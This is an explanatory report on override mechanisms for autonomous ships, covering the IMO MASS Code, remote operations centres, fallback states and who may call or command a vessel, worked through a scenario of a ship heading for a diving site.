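# Override switches for autonomous ships: who can call for human control, and how the switch can fail or be misused

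## Autonomous ships and the people who watch them from shore

An autonomous ship is a vessel that can steer itself for some or all of a voyage. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that sets safety rules for shipping, calls it a maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS. The IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) defines a MASS as a ship that can operate "to a varying degree" independently of human interaction. The technology has to add to, or replace, work that the crew would otherwise do, so more automation on the bridge does not by itself qualify a ship.

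Most of these ships still have people watching them, on board or ashore. Kei (2026), in *MASS Momentum*, sees the industry's attention moving from fully unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported ones. Kei works for ABS, a classification society, which sets technical standards for ships and inspects them.

Other people, such as a port official, a pilot or someone in a nearby boat, may also notice a danger that the ship's AI has missed. Anyone with a safety interest in how the ship behaves is a stakeholder. An override switch is the whole mechanism through which a stakeholder can call for an operator's attention and a human can then take control from the AI. Parts of this mechanism exist in rules, trials and design studies, but there is no standard device that all stakeholders can use.

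### How an autonomous ship passes another vessel

A small autonomous cargo ship crossing a fjord may meet a ferry approaching from its right. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) reviews the software that would normally handle such an encounter.

The ship first has to detect the ferry. Radar and lidar (ranging by laser pulse) measure the distance and direction of solid objects. One program separates open water from everything else in the camera images, and another labels the objects it has been trained to recognise. Ships also report their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). The software merges radar echoes and AIS reports into a track for each vessel, which is a running estimate of its position, course and speed. It then extends the ferry's track forward to predict where the ferry will be over the next few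 minutes.

The software then chooses a course. The international collision regulations, or COLREGs, set out which vessel gives way. When two power-driven vessels cross, the one that has the other on its starboard (right) side must keep clear, so here the cargo ship gives way. One established method for choosing a manoeuvre is scenario-based model predictive control. The software simulates a limited set of actions, such as holding course, turning 30 degrees to starboard or slowing down, against the predicted tracks. It gives each action a score, where lower is better, that combines the risk of collision, a penalty for breaking the regulations and the effort of the manoeuvre.

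Holding course takes no effort, but it brings the ship close to the ferry and breaks the give-way rule. Turning to starboard takes some effort and brings the ship safely behind the ferry. If the turn has the lowest penalty, the software sends it to the steering and propulsion systems, then repeats the cycle with new measurements.

An object that the software is not tracking and that its chart does not mark has no effect on this calculation. AIS fills only some of these gaps, because it covers only vessels that transmit, and a transmitter can broadcast a false position. IMO has begun to address false positions. According to its *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026), ships will be able to use VDES, an alternative to AIS that adds authentication, under regulations expected to take effect on 1 January 2028.

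### Degrees of autonomy

IMO sorts autonomous ships into four degrees, which Morgan (2026), in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, sets out as follows:

- Degree one: seafarers are on board, and automated systems support their decisions.
- Degree two: people at another location operate the ship, but seafarers remain on board.
- Degree three: people at another location control the ship, and there is no crew on board.
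- Degree four: the ship's own systems determine its actions without human direction.

Morgan writes that the MASS Code covers all four degrees of autonomy, but the Code's definitions do not include them. The Code instead uses modes of operation, which apply to individual functions. A function is autonomous or remotely operated, with or without people on board, and its mode can change between phases of a voyage.

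For someone who wants to intervene, a ship's modes are more useful to know than its degree of autonomy. A ship might steer itself across open water and come under remote control near the quay. Because the degree of autonomy describes the ship as a whole, a caller cannot tell from it whether a person is steering at that moment.

### The people ashore

A remote operations centre (ROC) is a place away from the ship where people can monitor it and run some or all of its functions. The operator is the person in the centre who answers calls and can intervene. Neurohr, Saager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* that automated ships still need monitoring and, in some situations, remote control.

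Most centres now assign one operator to each vessel, according to Christensen and colleagues, though the industry expects an operator or a small team to supervise many. Krogness, in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, describes how the SEAMLESS research project has designed for this. In normal operation, the shore crew's screens show only the most critical information about each ship. If a ship runs into difficulty, the crew receives an alert and the screens switch to a full view of that ship. If several ships have problems at once, responsibility passes to another remote crew. The economic appeal is that one crew can do the work of several. But an operator with a reduced view of each ship relies on a system or another person to point out the ship that needs attention.

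The link between ship and centre has also been studied less than one might expect. Neurohr and colleagues cite a review of risk models for automated ships in which only two studies explicitly dealt with communication with a remote operations centre. An override switch would depend on that link at least once and often twice, because the operator needs it to see what is happening and to send a command.

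The master has overall responsibility for the ship. Under the new IMO rules, autonomous ships still have a master, but the master need not be on board.

A vessel traffic service (VTS) is separate from a remote operations centre, which serves particular ships. The VTS serves the traffic as a whole in a defined area, informing, advising and in some countries directing ships, usually by radio. Its staff do not operate any ship's controls, but they may have a wider view of local waters than any one ship has. In Singapore, for example, the port authority has introduced a system that combines data from several sources into a real-time picture of port activity, according to CNA's *MPA, Ocean Infinity to trial autonomous and remote marine operations*.

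### Ships in service in late 2026

Two Norwegian vessels are supervised in different ways. Reach Remote 1 is a 24-metre vessel for mapping and inspecting the seabed. People ashore operate it with no crew on board, which puts it at about degree three. Marit is an all-electric vessel built to cross the Oslofjord without a crew. When Krogness described it, Marit was awaiting final approval and still carried two people who could take control if necessary, which made them the quickest override.

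Some operators already supervise several vessels from one place. *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People* (Haagensen, 2026) describes coastal surveillance in the Middle East, where staff at one onshore control centre can monitor multiple uncrewed vessels at the same time and intervene when required. Haagensen is an executive at Ocean Infinity, the marine technology firm that runs the operation, so this is the company's account of its own work. Singapore's port authority has agreed to hold trials with the same firm, partly to find out how to introduce such vessels and control centres safely in its port waters.

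Larger ships have also sailed autonomously in demonstrations. The Letitia, a 135-metre inland container vessel, left its berth, sailed through regular traffic in the Port of Rotterdam and docked again on its own. The skipper remained responsible and could intervene at any moment, according to The Maritime Executive's *Rotterdam Demonstration Marks Milestone in Autonomous Inland Shipping*. In Japan, the MEGURI 2040 project has run trials with four vessels and two remote operations centres. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) lists these trials among the information that governments submitted.

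The commercial market is moving fastest for small vessels. MarineLink's *Autonomy Offshore* (2026), drawing on figures from the consultancy Intelatus, reports that small survey craft mostly stay in national waters under national rules. Large ships in international trade are likely to develop cautiously until binding international rules arrive.

### The MASS Code and its timetable

Those rules are so far voluntary for governments. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the MASS Code at a session that closed on 22 May 2026, and the Code took effect on 1 July. Its general aim is to make autonomous ships as safe as conventional ones. For specific functions such as navigation and remote operation, it sets goals and leaves much of the technical solution to the designer.

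The Code applies to cargo ships covered by chapter I of SOLAS, the main international convention on safety at sea, and to their remote operations centres. It excludes high-speed cargo craft, warships and other government ships in non-commercial service. It also excludes passenger ships, although Morgan reports that IMO will consider including them as experience grows. In the resolution adopting the Code, the committee also invited governments to apply it, as far as practicable, to autonomous ships under 500 gross tonnage.

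The Code's scope leaves out many of the vessels now sailing, because Chapter I of SOLAS mainly covers larger ships on international voyages. Reach Remote 1 is small, Marit crosses a Norwegian fjord and the Letitia works on inland waterways, so their safety depends mostly on national or regional rules. The Code would not give a ferry passenger the right to call an operator.

IMO plans to develop a binding version of the Code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. An experience-building phase comes first, in which governments and companies report how the voluntary Code works in use. In May the committee's working group ran out of time to draft a framework for this phase, and the committee left the matter to its next session, scheduled for 14 to 18 December 2026 (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026). Until then, the phase has no agreed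 framework.

The later dates may well slip. Several delegations told the committee that the timetable looked unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead of 2032 for entry into force. The working group accepted that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption, and said it might have to revisit the timetable.

The Code already contains a safeguard for a ship that gets into trouble. Each ship has an operational envelope, which describes what it can do and under what conditions. If the ship cannot stay within that envelope, it should enter a predefined fallback state, the least dangerous condition it can reach, such as slowing, holding position or anchoring. It should also be able to notify its crew and operators. These measures help much less when the ship's systems don't detect that something has gone wrong.

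### A ship heading for a diving site

Suppose a diving company has told a harbour office that four people will be working under water that morning. A small boat flying a diver-down flag marks the site, but nobody has entered the site in the data that an incoming autonomous cargo ship uses. The ship is one nautical mile away and heading for the site at 10 knots, so it will arrive in six minutes.

The ship's sensors are working correctly. They detect the boat, and the software tracks it as a small stationary vessel and selects a course that clears it by a safe distance. That course runs over the divers. They have no AIS transmitter and the radar cannot detect them under water, so the software applies no penalty for passing above them.

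A seafarer who saw the flag would slow down and keep well away. Christensen and colleagues give this flag as an example of something conventional ship software does not interpret, because the correct action depends on what the flag means and the software works from shapes, positions and rules. They have tested an AI model that might supply the meaning. Without such a model, the site is an unknown unknown for this ship, a hazard that its designers did not foresee and its AI does not recognise. The ship's systems detect no departure from its operational envelope, so it enters no fallback state and sends no alert, and the operator may be looking at another vessel.

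The harbour official has the diving company's notice on the desk and can see the ship on the screen. If the ship had a crew, the official could radio the bridge and the officer on watch could turn away. Because this bridge is empty, the official must find out which centre is watching the ship, reach its operator and explain about the divers, all in time for the ship to slow down or turn within six minutes.

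## What an override can do: call, cue, stop or take control

The harbour official wants the ship to keep away from four divers under water, and several ways of doing that could be called an "override". The official can ask for an operator's attention. The operator can then tell the ship's software where the divers are, order the ship to slow down or stop, or steer it by hand. IMO's MASS Code uses the word only for the last of these, defining it as taking over control of functions that are running autonomously or remotely. By that definition, a person on board who takes the controls from a remote operator is also overriding.

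These acts leave different people in charge of the ship, and a mistake costs much more in some of them than in others.

### The four acts at the diving site

A call asks for an operator's attention but leaves the ship's software in control of course and speed. At 10 knots, the ship travels about 310 metres for every minute the caller spends explaining the problem. A mistaken call, such as one made to protect divers who have already left, doesn't affect the ship, but it takes up operator time that another ship may have needed.

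A cue gives the software information to act on. Here the operator could mark a circle around the dive boat as closed on the chart. The software would then penalise any course through the circle, without having to interpret the flag. It would still choose the route around the circle and have to avoid other traffic.

Asplund and Ulfvengren (2022), in *Engineer-Centred Design Factors and Methodological Approach for Maritime Autonomy Emergency Response Systems*, gave Swedish maritime operators a similar problem. In one simulated scenario, a temporary restricted area lies across the ship's route, and only the control centre has received the notice. One participant described spending much of the working day on the phone, asking, for example, whether divers were in the water, and thought a website for restricted areas would work just as well.

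The harbour official probably could not send this cue directly. Asplund and Ulfvengren expect designers to limit the information sources that a ship accepts, because each one gives an attacker another way in. An operator can assess an uncertain report from a stranger and decide what to enter.

A mistaken cue may only cause a needless detour. The mistake is more serious if the operator draws the circle in the wrong place and moves on to another ship, believing that the divers are safe, so the operator has to check the new route first. A larger change of route may also need a second decision. The 2024 draft of the Code, quoted by Christensen and colleagues, did not let the navigation system change the voyage plan without human approval. Their own system is designed to make only short manoeuvres that leave the plan unchanged.

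An order to enter a fallback state makes the software suspend the voyage and carry out a manoeuvre the designers have prepared. The designers have already made most of the decisions, but the operator decides when the voyage resumes. At the diving site, a person has to give this order because the ship's systems have detected nothing wrong.

One of Asplund and Ulfvengren's participants was faced with a ship approaching an area where people were diving. The participant would have slowed the ship, if authorized to do so, and then contacted whoever was responsible for the decision. The participant thought a traffic operator should be able to drop the anchor if there was no time to call anyone.

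Slowing from 10 knots to 5 would give the operator slightly less than six more minutes, because the ship takes time to lose speed. Slowing would not turn the ship away from the divers. If the divers had already left, the ship would arrive late, and vessels behind it might have to slow down or go round.

A takeover gives the operator control of steering and speed. In the system that Christensen and colleagues tested in a harbour, the operator's joystick takes priority over the automatic controls. The operator could turn away from the divers without waiting for the software to respond to a cue, but would also have to deal with everything else nearby, including any ferry approaching from the right.

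That makes a mistaken takeover potentially the most dangerous of the four. An operator with an incomplete picture might steer away from the divers and towards a vessel that the software had been avoiding. *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* (Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud, 2020) also describes mode confusion, in which people believe that the automation is in one mode when it is in another. An operator might take the joystick and assume that the software was still watching for traffic, and if it was not, nobody would be watching.

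The operator can take several of these actions in turn. With six minutes left, it makes sense to slow the ship first, then mark the diving site and check the new route. If that route still crosses the site, the operator can take control. Slowing early does little harm if the official turns out to be wrong, and it gives the operator more time for each later step.

### What "failsafe" means

Strictly, a device is failsafe if its own failure, or the failure of the link it depends on, leads to a safer condition without anyone having to notice or act. A train's air brake is failsafe because air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst hose applies them. People often use the term more loosely for any emergency control.

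By this definition, an ordinary stop button in a remote operations centre is not failsafe, because it works only if someone presses it and the order reaches the ship over the link. If the link is down, the ship carries on at 10 knots.

With a switch that acts on signal loss, the centre sends the ship a regular signal, and the ship enters a fallback state if the signal stops. A power cut at the centre or a broken antenna then has the same effect as an operator's order to enter that state.

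Øie and colleagues at DNV GL, a classification society, suggest both designs in a study for the European Maritime Safety Agency. The study covers three identical crewless ships on a route between Gothenburg and Frederikshavn, supervised by one bridge operator and one engine operator. They recommend that all three ships enter a fallback state if they lose the link or stop receiving critical information. They also suggest considering an emergency stop button that puts the whole fleet into fallback.

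These suggestions came from a workshop of industry experts and an analysis of how a collision might happen. Øie and colleagues had too little data to quantify the risks, so their study doesn't show how many accidents either switch would prevent.

If a switch stops the ship when the radio link is lost, anyone who can jam the link can stop the ship. The switch will also sometimes stop the ship unnecessarily, because radio links drop out briefly. The designer therefore has to choose how long the ship waits before it reacts. In a 30-second wait, a ship at 10 knots travels about 150 metres without supervision. With a much shorter wait, the ship might stop at every brief dropout, including in places where stopping is dangerous.

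This kind of switch would not help the divers either, because the link is working, so the signal arrives on time and the ship carries on. Øie and colleagues identify the same gap in the ship's alarms, since a system that has not detected that it missed an object will not alert the operator. Somebody has to see the danger and press a button. A ship therefore needs both kinds of switch, one for a broken link and one for a hazard that its software has missed.

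*Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (Arnaoot, 2025) proposes fitting the vessel with two computers that run side by side. The main one navigates, and a simpler backup monitors it. If the main computer stops sending data at the required rate, or sends commands that the backup classifies as dangerous, the backup cuts the main computer's power, steers the vessel to the nearest safe point and informs the control station. People on board or ashore can also disengage the automatic controls and steer the vessel themselves.

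The first trigger is failsafe in the strict sense, because a crashed main computer goes silent and that silence starts the response. The second trigger depends on the backup correctly detecting a fault. If the backup also has no information about the divers, it will not detect a problem with a course over them. A faulty backup might also shut down a working main computer. Arnaoot's proposal came from work on a small rubber-hulled boat for use in ports, so a large ship would need its own tests.

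Under the guidance that Øie and colleagues use, a ship's ability to stay safe should not depend only on the fail-to-safe properties of a single system or component. For example, a second steering system can take over if the first fails, and the ship might hold its position if its collision-avoidance system fails.

### A ship has no universal safe state

A failsafe device needs a safer state to switch to. For a train this is usually simple, because a stopped train stays on its rails. A ship keeps moving after its engine stops, and once it has lost its speed through the water, the wind and current carry it.

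Suppose the cargo ship takes four minutes to stop from 10 knots, slowing at a steady rate. It will travel about 620 metres in that time, a distance it covers in two minutes at 10 knots. If the operator orders it to stop when it is two minutes from the divers, it will stop where they are.

Small boats can give a misleading impression of how quickly a ship can stop. In a worked example, Arnaoot assumes that a vessel moving at 10 metres per second (about 19 knots) can stop within 10 metres. Arnaoot calls the example oversimplified, and a loaded cargo ship would need far more distance to stop.

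After the ship stops, it may drift. A two-knot current carries it about 60 metres every minute. The ship also becomes harder to steer as it slows, because a rudder works by deflecting the water flowing past it.

Øie and colleagues give ten examples of what they call minimum risk conditions, which are their version of fallback states. A ship can:

- stay moored at the quay
- move away from the quay and other vessels
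- sail to a safe place with reduced capabilities
- move as slowly as possible or necessary
- go to the next waypoint and stop there
- call for help, for example from a tug
- drop an emergency anchor
- run aground on a beach under control
- keep its position
- abort work such as loading or refuelling.

Some of these are opposites. Staying at the quay may be right in a storm and wrong if the quay is on fire.

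The following table compares four common responses in three places. It assumes that the ship's engines and steering still work.

| Response | Open sea | Narrow strait with a current | Beside a ferry berth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Usually safe, and gives people more time to decide | The ship steers less well and the current can push it sideways | Reduces the force of a collision, but keeps the ship in the ferry's way for longer |
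| Hold position | Possible if the ship can resist the wind and waves | Needs constant power and may block the channel | May stop a ferry from docking or leaving |
| Anchor | The water may be too deep | Stops the drift if the anchor holds, but the ship may swing across the channel | The ship may swing into the berth or an arriving ferry |
| Continue | Reasonable for a time if the way ahead is clear | Often best until the ship has left the strait | Dangerous if the course leads towards the berth |

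In open sea, slowing down is a good first response to most problems. In the strait, it may be safer to keep going and stop in the wider water beyond, unless the danger is in the strait itself. Near the ferry berth, none of the four responses is clearly good, and the ship would do better to move away while it still can.

Anchoring also requires knowing where cables and pipes lie on the seabed, as one of Asplund and Ulfvengren's participants pointed out. At the diving site, the operator would have to anchor far enough away that the ship could not swing over the divers. Holding position close to them would also be dangerous, because the ship would have to keep its propellers or thrusters running.

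A fallback state only has to avoid an intolerable risk, so it does not have to be the safest condition possible. This is why ISO/TS 23860, the International Organization for Standardization's vocabulary for autonomous ships, uses "fallback" instead of "minimal risk condition" (Rødseth and Wennersberg, 2023, *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*). A ship at anchor in a busy strait may still be in some danger, but less than if it were drifting.

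### Choosing the fallback in advance

When a ship is in trouble, there is little time to work out which response suits its surroundings, so designers prepare the options before it sails. They start from the operational envelope, which under the MASS Code covers the area where the ship will operate, the traffic and radio coverage there, the limits set by weather and sea, and the division of work between people and machines. If the envelope includes a strait with a strong current, they have to find a fallback that works there.

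Each system on board also has its own operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it can work as intended. A camera may be outside its domain in fog while the radar still works. If the ship as a whole can carry on safely, the Code calls this a degraded state, and the ship does not need to enter fallback. If the radar then fails, the ship may no longer be able to stay within its envelope, and it should begin its fallback response.

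That response includes getting into the fallback state, staying there safely and eventually recovering from it. Under the Code, designers should define all of this in advance, in a testable form. They should also assess the risks and show that the fallback state will not make matters worse for people, other ships, infrastructure or the sea. A ship can have several fallback states for different failures.

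Øie and colleagues rank the options in order. If the ship cannot reach or stay in the first condition, it tries the next. In a strait, the ship might first try to continue slowly to an anchorage beyond the strait, then anchor at once if the engine fails. The ship can choose between the prepared options during the voyage. In crowded waters, it should have at least two available at all times.

The last-resort state has to meet stricter conditions than the options before it. The ship should normally be able to stay in it indefinitely, and reaching it should not depend only on an operator. Holding position with thrusters would be a poor last resort because the ship will eventually run out of fuel or battery power.

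Øie and colleagues also want ships to avoid unnecessary fallback. If designers expect a piece of equipment to fail more than once a year, the ship should be able to continue despite that failure. Their approach draws on DNV GL's 2018 guideline for autonomous and remotely operated ships.

Their fleet emergency stop button shows why the prepared list is important. If it worked as they describe, a single press might keep one ship at the quay, make another hold position in open water and send a third slowly through a strait to its next waypoint. The name "stop button" could mislead an operator into expecting all three to stop.

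Rødseth and Wennersberg add a rule about time, which they explain with an autopilot. The crew can safely leave the autopilot to steer and turn their attention elsewhere if there is nothing ahead for long enough, or if they connect it to a radar that will warn them early enough. Near obstacles without such a radar, somebody has to watch it continuously, even though the autopilot is doing the same job.

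They call this constrained autonomy. The software may control the ship without supervision only in conditions where it can warn an operator in time, which they write as:

T<sub>DL</sub> > T<sub>MR</sub>

T<sub>DL</sub> is the minimum time ahead for which the software can reliably predict that it will not need an operator. T<sub>MR</sub> is the longest time the operator needs to understand the situation and take control safely. Suppose nobody ashore is on duty, and the crew are asleep and need 20 minutes to respond. T<sub>DL</sub> must then be more than 20 minutes. If two ships approach head-on at 10 knots each, they close nearly seven nautical miles in that time, so the radar has to detect the other ship from at least that far away. Rødseth and Wennersberg think this may be feasible in open sea and fair weather.

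When conditions change, the software alerts the operator in time to act. Rødseth and Wennersberg treat this handover as a normal part of the design. Fallback begins only when the people and the software together can no longer keep the ship within its operational envelope.

The rule works only if the software's prediction is right, and at the diving site it is wrong. Asplund and Ulfvengren acknowledge this limit in their study, noting that a ship that meets an unknown unknown may have an accident without signalling an emergency. The prepared fallback is still useful then, but a person has to trigger it.

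### When a cue is enough

Asplund and Ulfvengren suggest that operators could often send cues instead of taking over. Experienced operators may recognise risks that the ship's designers did not consider, and may be tempted to take control even when the danger is slight. A cue lets the ship's software use what the operator has noticed while it continues to steer.

One of their participants received a warning from a simulated ship about a group of kayaks. The participant first dismissed it, because the ship should have been able to recognise kayaks on camera and radar, but then thought that a worried kayaker might turn back and create a new situation. The interviewer asked whether the operator would then tell the ship that one kayak was hesitating, and the participant agreed. Software that could use this information might allow for a wider range of movements and leave the kayaks more room.

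Avoiding a takeover also helps the other ships the operator is supervising. Øie and colleagues warn that an operator busy with one ship may leave the others partly or fully unsupervised, and they suggest considering whether those ships should then enter fallback. If they did, an operator who took over one ship because of kayaks might cause two others to stop.

A cue is much less useful when the failure is in the AI's reasoning. If the software has mistaken a moving ferry for part of the quay, telling it the ferry's position may not help, because it may still treat the ferry as a fixed object. Asplund and Ulfvengren accept this point and recommend cues for a ship whose automation is mostly working. When large parts of the automation have broken down, the operator needs direct control, without conflicting commands from the ship.

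The operator may not know which of these situations the ship is in. In another session, a participant looked at the ship's new route, thought it seemed correct, and removed a warning without realising that several components had broken down. An operator who made the same mistake at sea might send a cue to a ship that needed a takeover.

A cue can also fail when nothing on the ship is broken, because the software has no way to use the information. An operator can enter "there are divers here" as a closed area on a chart, but it is harder to enter "the skipper of that fishing boat has misunderstood us". If the software accepts only positions and areas, the operator has to take control or find an equivalent, such as a wider safety margin around the boat.

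Asplund and Ulfvengren's evidence for cues is limited. They interviewed eight operators, who each explained their reasoning while working through three to five scenarios. The sessions were a good way to learn what operators notice and what information they want, but they did not compare cues with takeovers, so it remains unclear which would lead to fewer accidents.

An operator can check whether a cue has worked. After the operator marks the diving site, the ship's planned route should bend around it, and the ship should start to follow the new route. If either does not happen, the operator should stop relying on cues and order a fallback or take over. With six minutes left, there is probably time to try a cue. With one minute left, the ship is about 300 metres from the divers, and the operator should take over and turn away immediately.

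## Who may call and who may command

The harbour official who knows about the divers cannot steer the ship away from them and, in many ports, has no authority to tell the operator, who can, what to do. Anyone designing an override switch therefore has to decide who gets the right to call and who gets the right to command. The right to call lets a person get an operator's attention. The right to command lets a person change what the ship does, by sending a cue, ordering a fallback state or taking over.

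Crewed ships already separate the right to call from the right to command. Anyone with a marine VHF radio, the short-range set that most vessels carry, can call a ship's bridge, and the officer on watch decides how to respond. If autonomous ships followed the same rule, a kayaker could report a danger but not stop the ship. It is harder to decide whether people such as traffic operators and pilots should be able to command the ship, because they know the local waters well but do not work for the ship's owner.

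### What each stakeholder can see and do

The table below describes a crewless ship near the coast. Powers vary between countries, so the last column gives the usual position.

| Stakeholder | What they may notice that the AI has missed | How they can reach the centre today | Power over the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's operator | A notice or report that never reached the ship | Works there | Can send a cue, order a fallback state or take over |
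| Master | A voyage plan that no longer suits the conditions | Works there or on board | Has overall responsibility and can intervene |
| Vessel traffic service | Two ships due to meet in a bad place | VHF radio, or telephone if it has the number | Advises, and in some countries gives orders |
| Port | Divers, a closed berth or a crane working over the water | VHF radio, or through the owner's local agent | Can usually refuse entry or a berth |
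| Pilot | An unusual current or the habits of a local ferry | VHF radio, or equipment on board | Usually advises the master |
| Passengers | Smoke, a fall or somebody in the water | A crew member or an intercom, if the ship has one | None |
| Nearby crews | That the ship has misunderstood what they are doing | VHF radio or sound signals | None |
| Public | A swimmer or a capsized dinghy | Usually only through the coastguard or emergency services | None |

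Some of this knowledge never appears on a chart. In an interview with Asplund and Ulfvengren, a traffic operator described a spot where the service tries to prevent ships from meeting. Most captains and pilots avoid meeting there anyway. If two ships are due to meet there in fog, the service talks to them and gets at least one to change speed. A ship's AI could have accurate depths for the channel and still plan to meet another ship there, because the guideline against it is internal to the traffic service.

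Nearby crews know their own intentions, which the AI can only predict from their movements. If they doubt that a ship is doing enough to avoid them, the COLREGs require them to sound at least five short blasts. An officer on the bridge would hear the blasts and look up. On a crewless ship, the signal is useful only if a microphone picks it up and either the software or an operator recognises it.

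A pilot normally boards near the port and advises the master, who in most countries keeps command. A crewless ship has nobody on the bridge to advise, so the pilot could either speak to the operator by radio or board and use the ship's own controls. A pilot who took the controls would be steering the ship alone, with far more power than most pilots have now.

Passengers can report things that a navigation system does not monitor. The MASS Code excludes passenger ships, but small autonomous ferries already carry people. According to Park, Johnsen and colleagues, MF Estelle, launched in Stockholm in 2023, was the world's first commercial autonomous passenger ferry. They see significant safety challenges in replacing the operators on board with a remote centre that manages several vessels. Once there is no crew on board, a passenger who sees smoke will need an intercom or a call button to report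 it.

Members of the public may be the only witnesses where no authority is watching. One of Asplund and Ulfvengren's participants pointed out that a diving operation could start anywhere on a ship's route, including outside any traffic service's area, and asked how the people monitoring the ship would find out.

### How a caller gets through

IMO's MASS Code classes most of these people as "third parties", meaning those who deal with the ship or its remote operations centre without taking part in the ship's operation. Examples include traffic services, ports, pilots and people in distress. The centre should have reliable means of communicating with them.

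The Code also says that a remote control station should be able to monitor what the ship receives by radio and reply through the ship. The harbour official could then call the ship by name on VHF, as if it had a crew, and the ship would relay the call to the operator. The official might not need to find out which centre is watching.

This route has some weak points. It fails if the link between the ship and the centre is down. An operator who supervises several ships has to follow several radios at once, each carrying traffic from a different stretch of water. Swimmers and people on the beach rarely have a VHF radio. The Code doesn't set a time limit for the operator to answer.

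Calling the centre directly may be slower. The record attached to a ship's safety certificate lists the location and company of each centre approved to work with the ship, but the standard form has no separate field for an emergency telephone number. The centre may also be in another country. IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* includes centres outside the flag State (the country where the ship is registered) among the issues for the group to consider.

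If a ship has more than one approved centre, the caller may reach the wrong one. Under the Code, both the centre and the ship should clearly show where control lies, but that does not help someone on shore who can see neither display.

The Code is more specific about people the ship has rescued, who should receive information and a way to communicate with a centre. It also calls for a means of communication between outside firefighters, the ship and the centre. It makes no such specific arrangement for a person in the water ahead of the ship, who may need an operator more urgently than somebody already safe on deck.

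### What the MASS Code says about command

The Code gives command to a much smaller group. Every ship should have a human master who is responsible for it in all modes of operation and has the means to intervene when necessary. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at a time. A new master should have enough time to understand the situation before taking responsibility.

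The master may work at a remote operations centre, but if there are "crew or persons on board", the master should be on board too. Read literally, this would mean the master should be on board whenever a pilot or a repair technician boards a crewless ship. That would make it hard to run the ship without a crew in any port that requires a pilot to board.

Operators and crew responsible for managing the ship should be able to understand the information from its systems, supervise those systems, and intervene or override them if required. Under the navigation chapter, people should also be able to override the system from any location where they can control navigation. The means of override should be simple to use, work immediately and be independent of the system being overridden. For example, a joystick that sent its commands through the navigation software would stop working if that software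 crashed.

An earlier draft of the Code required override to be possible at all times. The adopted override provision omits that wording, but another provision says that operators and crew should "always be able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions. To meet this provision, an owner needs enough staff as well as working equipment. A joystick is not enough if the only person who can use it is busy with another ship. Because the Code is voluntary, it uses "should" where a binding rule would use "shall".

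Under the Code, only one location can control the ship at a time. If the master and the operator are at different control stations, the master can tell the operator what to do or take over the controls. After an emergency alarm, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control until the emergency is over.

Under the adopted Code, only the master may approve a change to the voyage plan. If the detour around the diving site is larger than the plan allows, the operator also has to reach the master, and both decisions have to be made within the same six minutes.

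### The BOAUT safety case

The most detailed proposal for dividing these tasks comes from BOAUT, a research project by KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and its partners. According to the University of York's *Boundaries Of AUTonomy (BOAUT)*, the project defined what a remote operations centre can be expected to contribute to the safety of a fully autonomous ship. This definition became the basis of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

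The argument is that the ship can respond only to hazards its designers foresaw, so the centre's main task is to deal with hazards the ship does not recognise. Non-experts at the centre filter incoming warnings and reports and pass the serious ones to experts, who can take control in an emergency. A wider range of stakeholders supplies information, because neither the ship nor the centre will know about every diver in the water.

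One operator told Asplund and Ulfvengren that an interested fifteen-year-old could do the filtering, by noticing that something might become a problem and calling in a team of experts. The researchers warn against taking this literally, and read it as a claim that experience at sea is not the most important qualification. They also observed that operators who played down the need for expertise went on to reason about hazards in complicated ways during their own sessions. Whoever filters reports has to recognise a serious one, and somebody who does not know what a diver-down flag means might dismiss the harbour official's call.

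The MASS Code appears to allow this arrangement. Remote operators must be at least as qualified as the international convention on seafarers' training requires. But the Code defines a remote operator as someone who operates the ship's functions, so a person who only answers calls may not need the same qualifications, though the expert who takes control would.

Getting information from more people is still an unsolved part of the plan. The University of York lists three topics that need more attention after BOAUT, including how to make dependable use of information from untrusted sources, such as the public. If a caller on a beach reports divers but the ship's cameras show only a small boat, the operator's display should include the report and mark it as unconfirmed. Asplund and Ulfvengren recommend the same for any emergency system that uses such reports.

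Another problem for the safety case is that the person best placed to act may lack the authority to do so. Asplund and Ulfvengren's participants thought that staff who manage traffic were as likely to have to prevent an accident as staff who manage the owner's fleet. But Swedish traffic services only advise ships and have no legal right to give them orders. A Swedish traffic operator who was the first to see the ship approaching the divers would still have to persuade someone else to slow it down.

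The participant who wanted traffic operators to be able to slow or anchor a ship was responding to this problem. The suggestion is one person's opinion, so it is better evidence of the problem than of the right solution.

Alternatively, the traffic service could run the centre. Asplund and Ulfvengren note that nobody has yet settled who will be able to take control of a ship in an emergency, and that operators might work for private shipping companies or public traffic services. Using traffic service operators would give control to people with local knowledge. It would also make a public body directly responsible for steering private ships, and a ship on a long voyage would need to change centres each time it entered a new area.

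### National rules and the EU AI Act

In the United States, recent Coast Guard guidance makes it easier to find out whom to call. *Oversight of Unmanned, Autonomous and Remote-Control Operations*, dated 1 June 2026, is a work instruction for the officers who assess such vessels. It imposes no legally binding requirements.

According to the National Law Review, the Coast Guard asks owners and operators of unmanned vessels to tell the Captain of the Port, its officer in charge of safety in a port area, about their plans in advance. They should be ready to supply a point of contact, the schedule and location, the vessel's control modes and its emergency procedures. They should also explain how the vessel will comply with the COLREGs, including the duty to keep a lookout by sight and hearing. According to Marine Technology News (2026), the Coast Guard also strongly recommends notifying its nearest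 command centre.

If the cargo ship's owner had done this, the Coast Guard would have had a contact for the vessel before it came near the divers, and the harbour official could have found the operator with one call to a familiar office. The contact number has to reach someone who can alert the operator at any hour. A sales office that closes at five o'clock would not help much.

The instruction is stricter about crews on vessels that the Coast Guard inspects. The National Law Review reports that, for these vessels, the officer who approves a proposal may not accept fewer crew than the legal minimum. The instruction states that it does not implement the MASS Code. It gives outsiders no access to a ship's controls.

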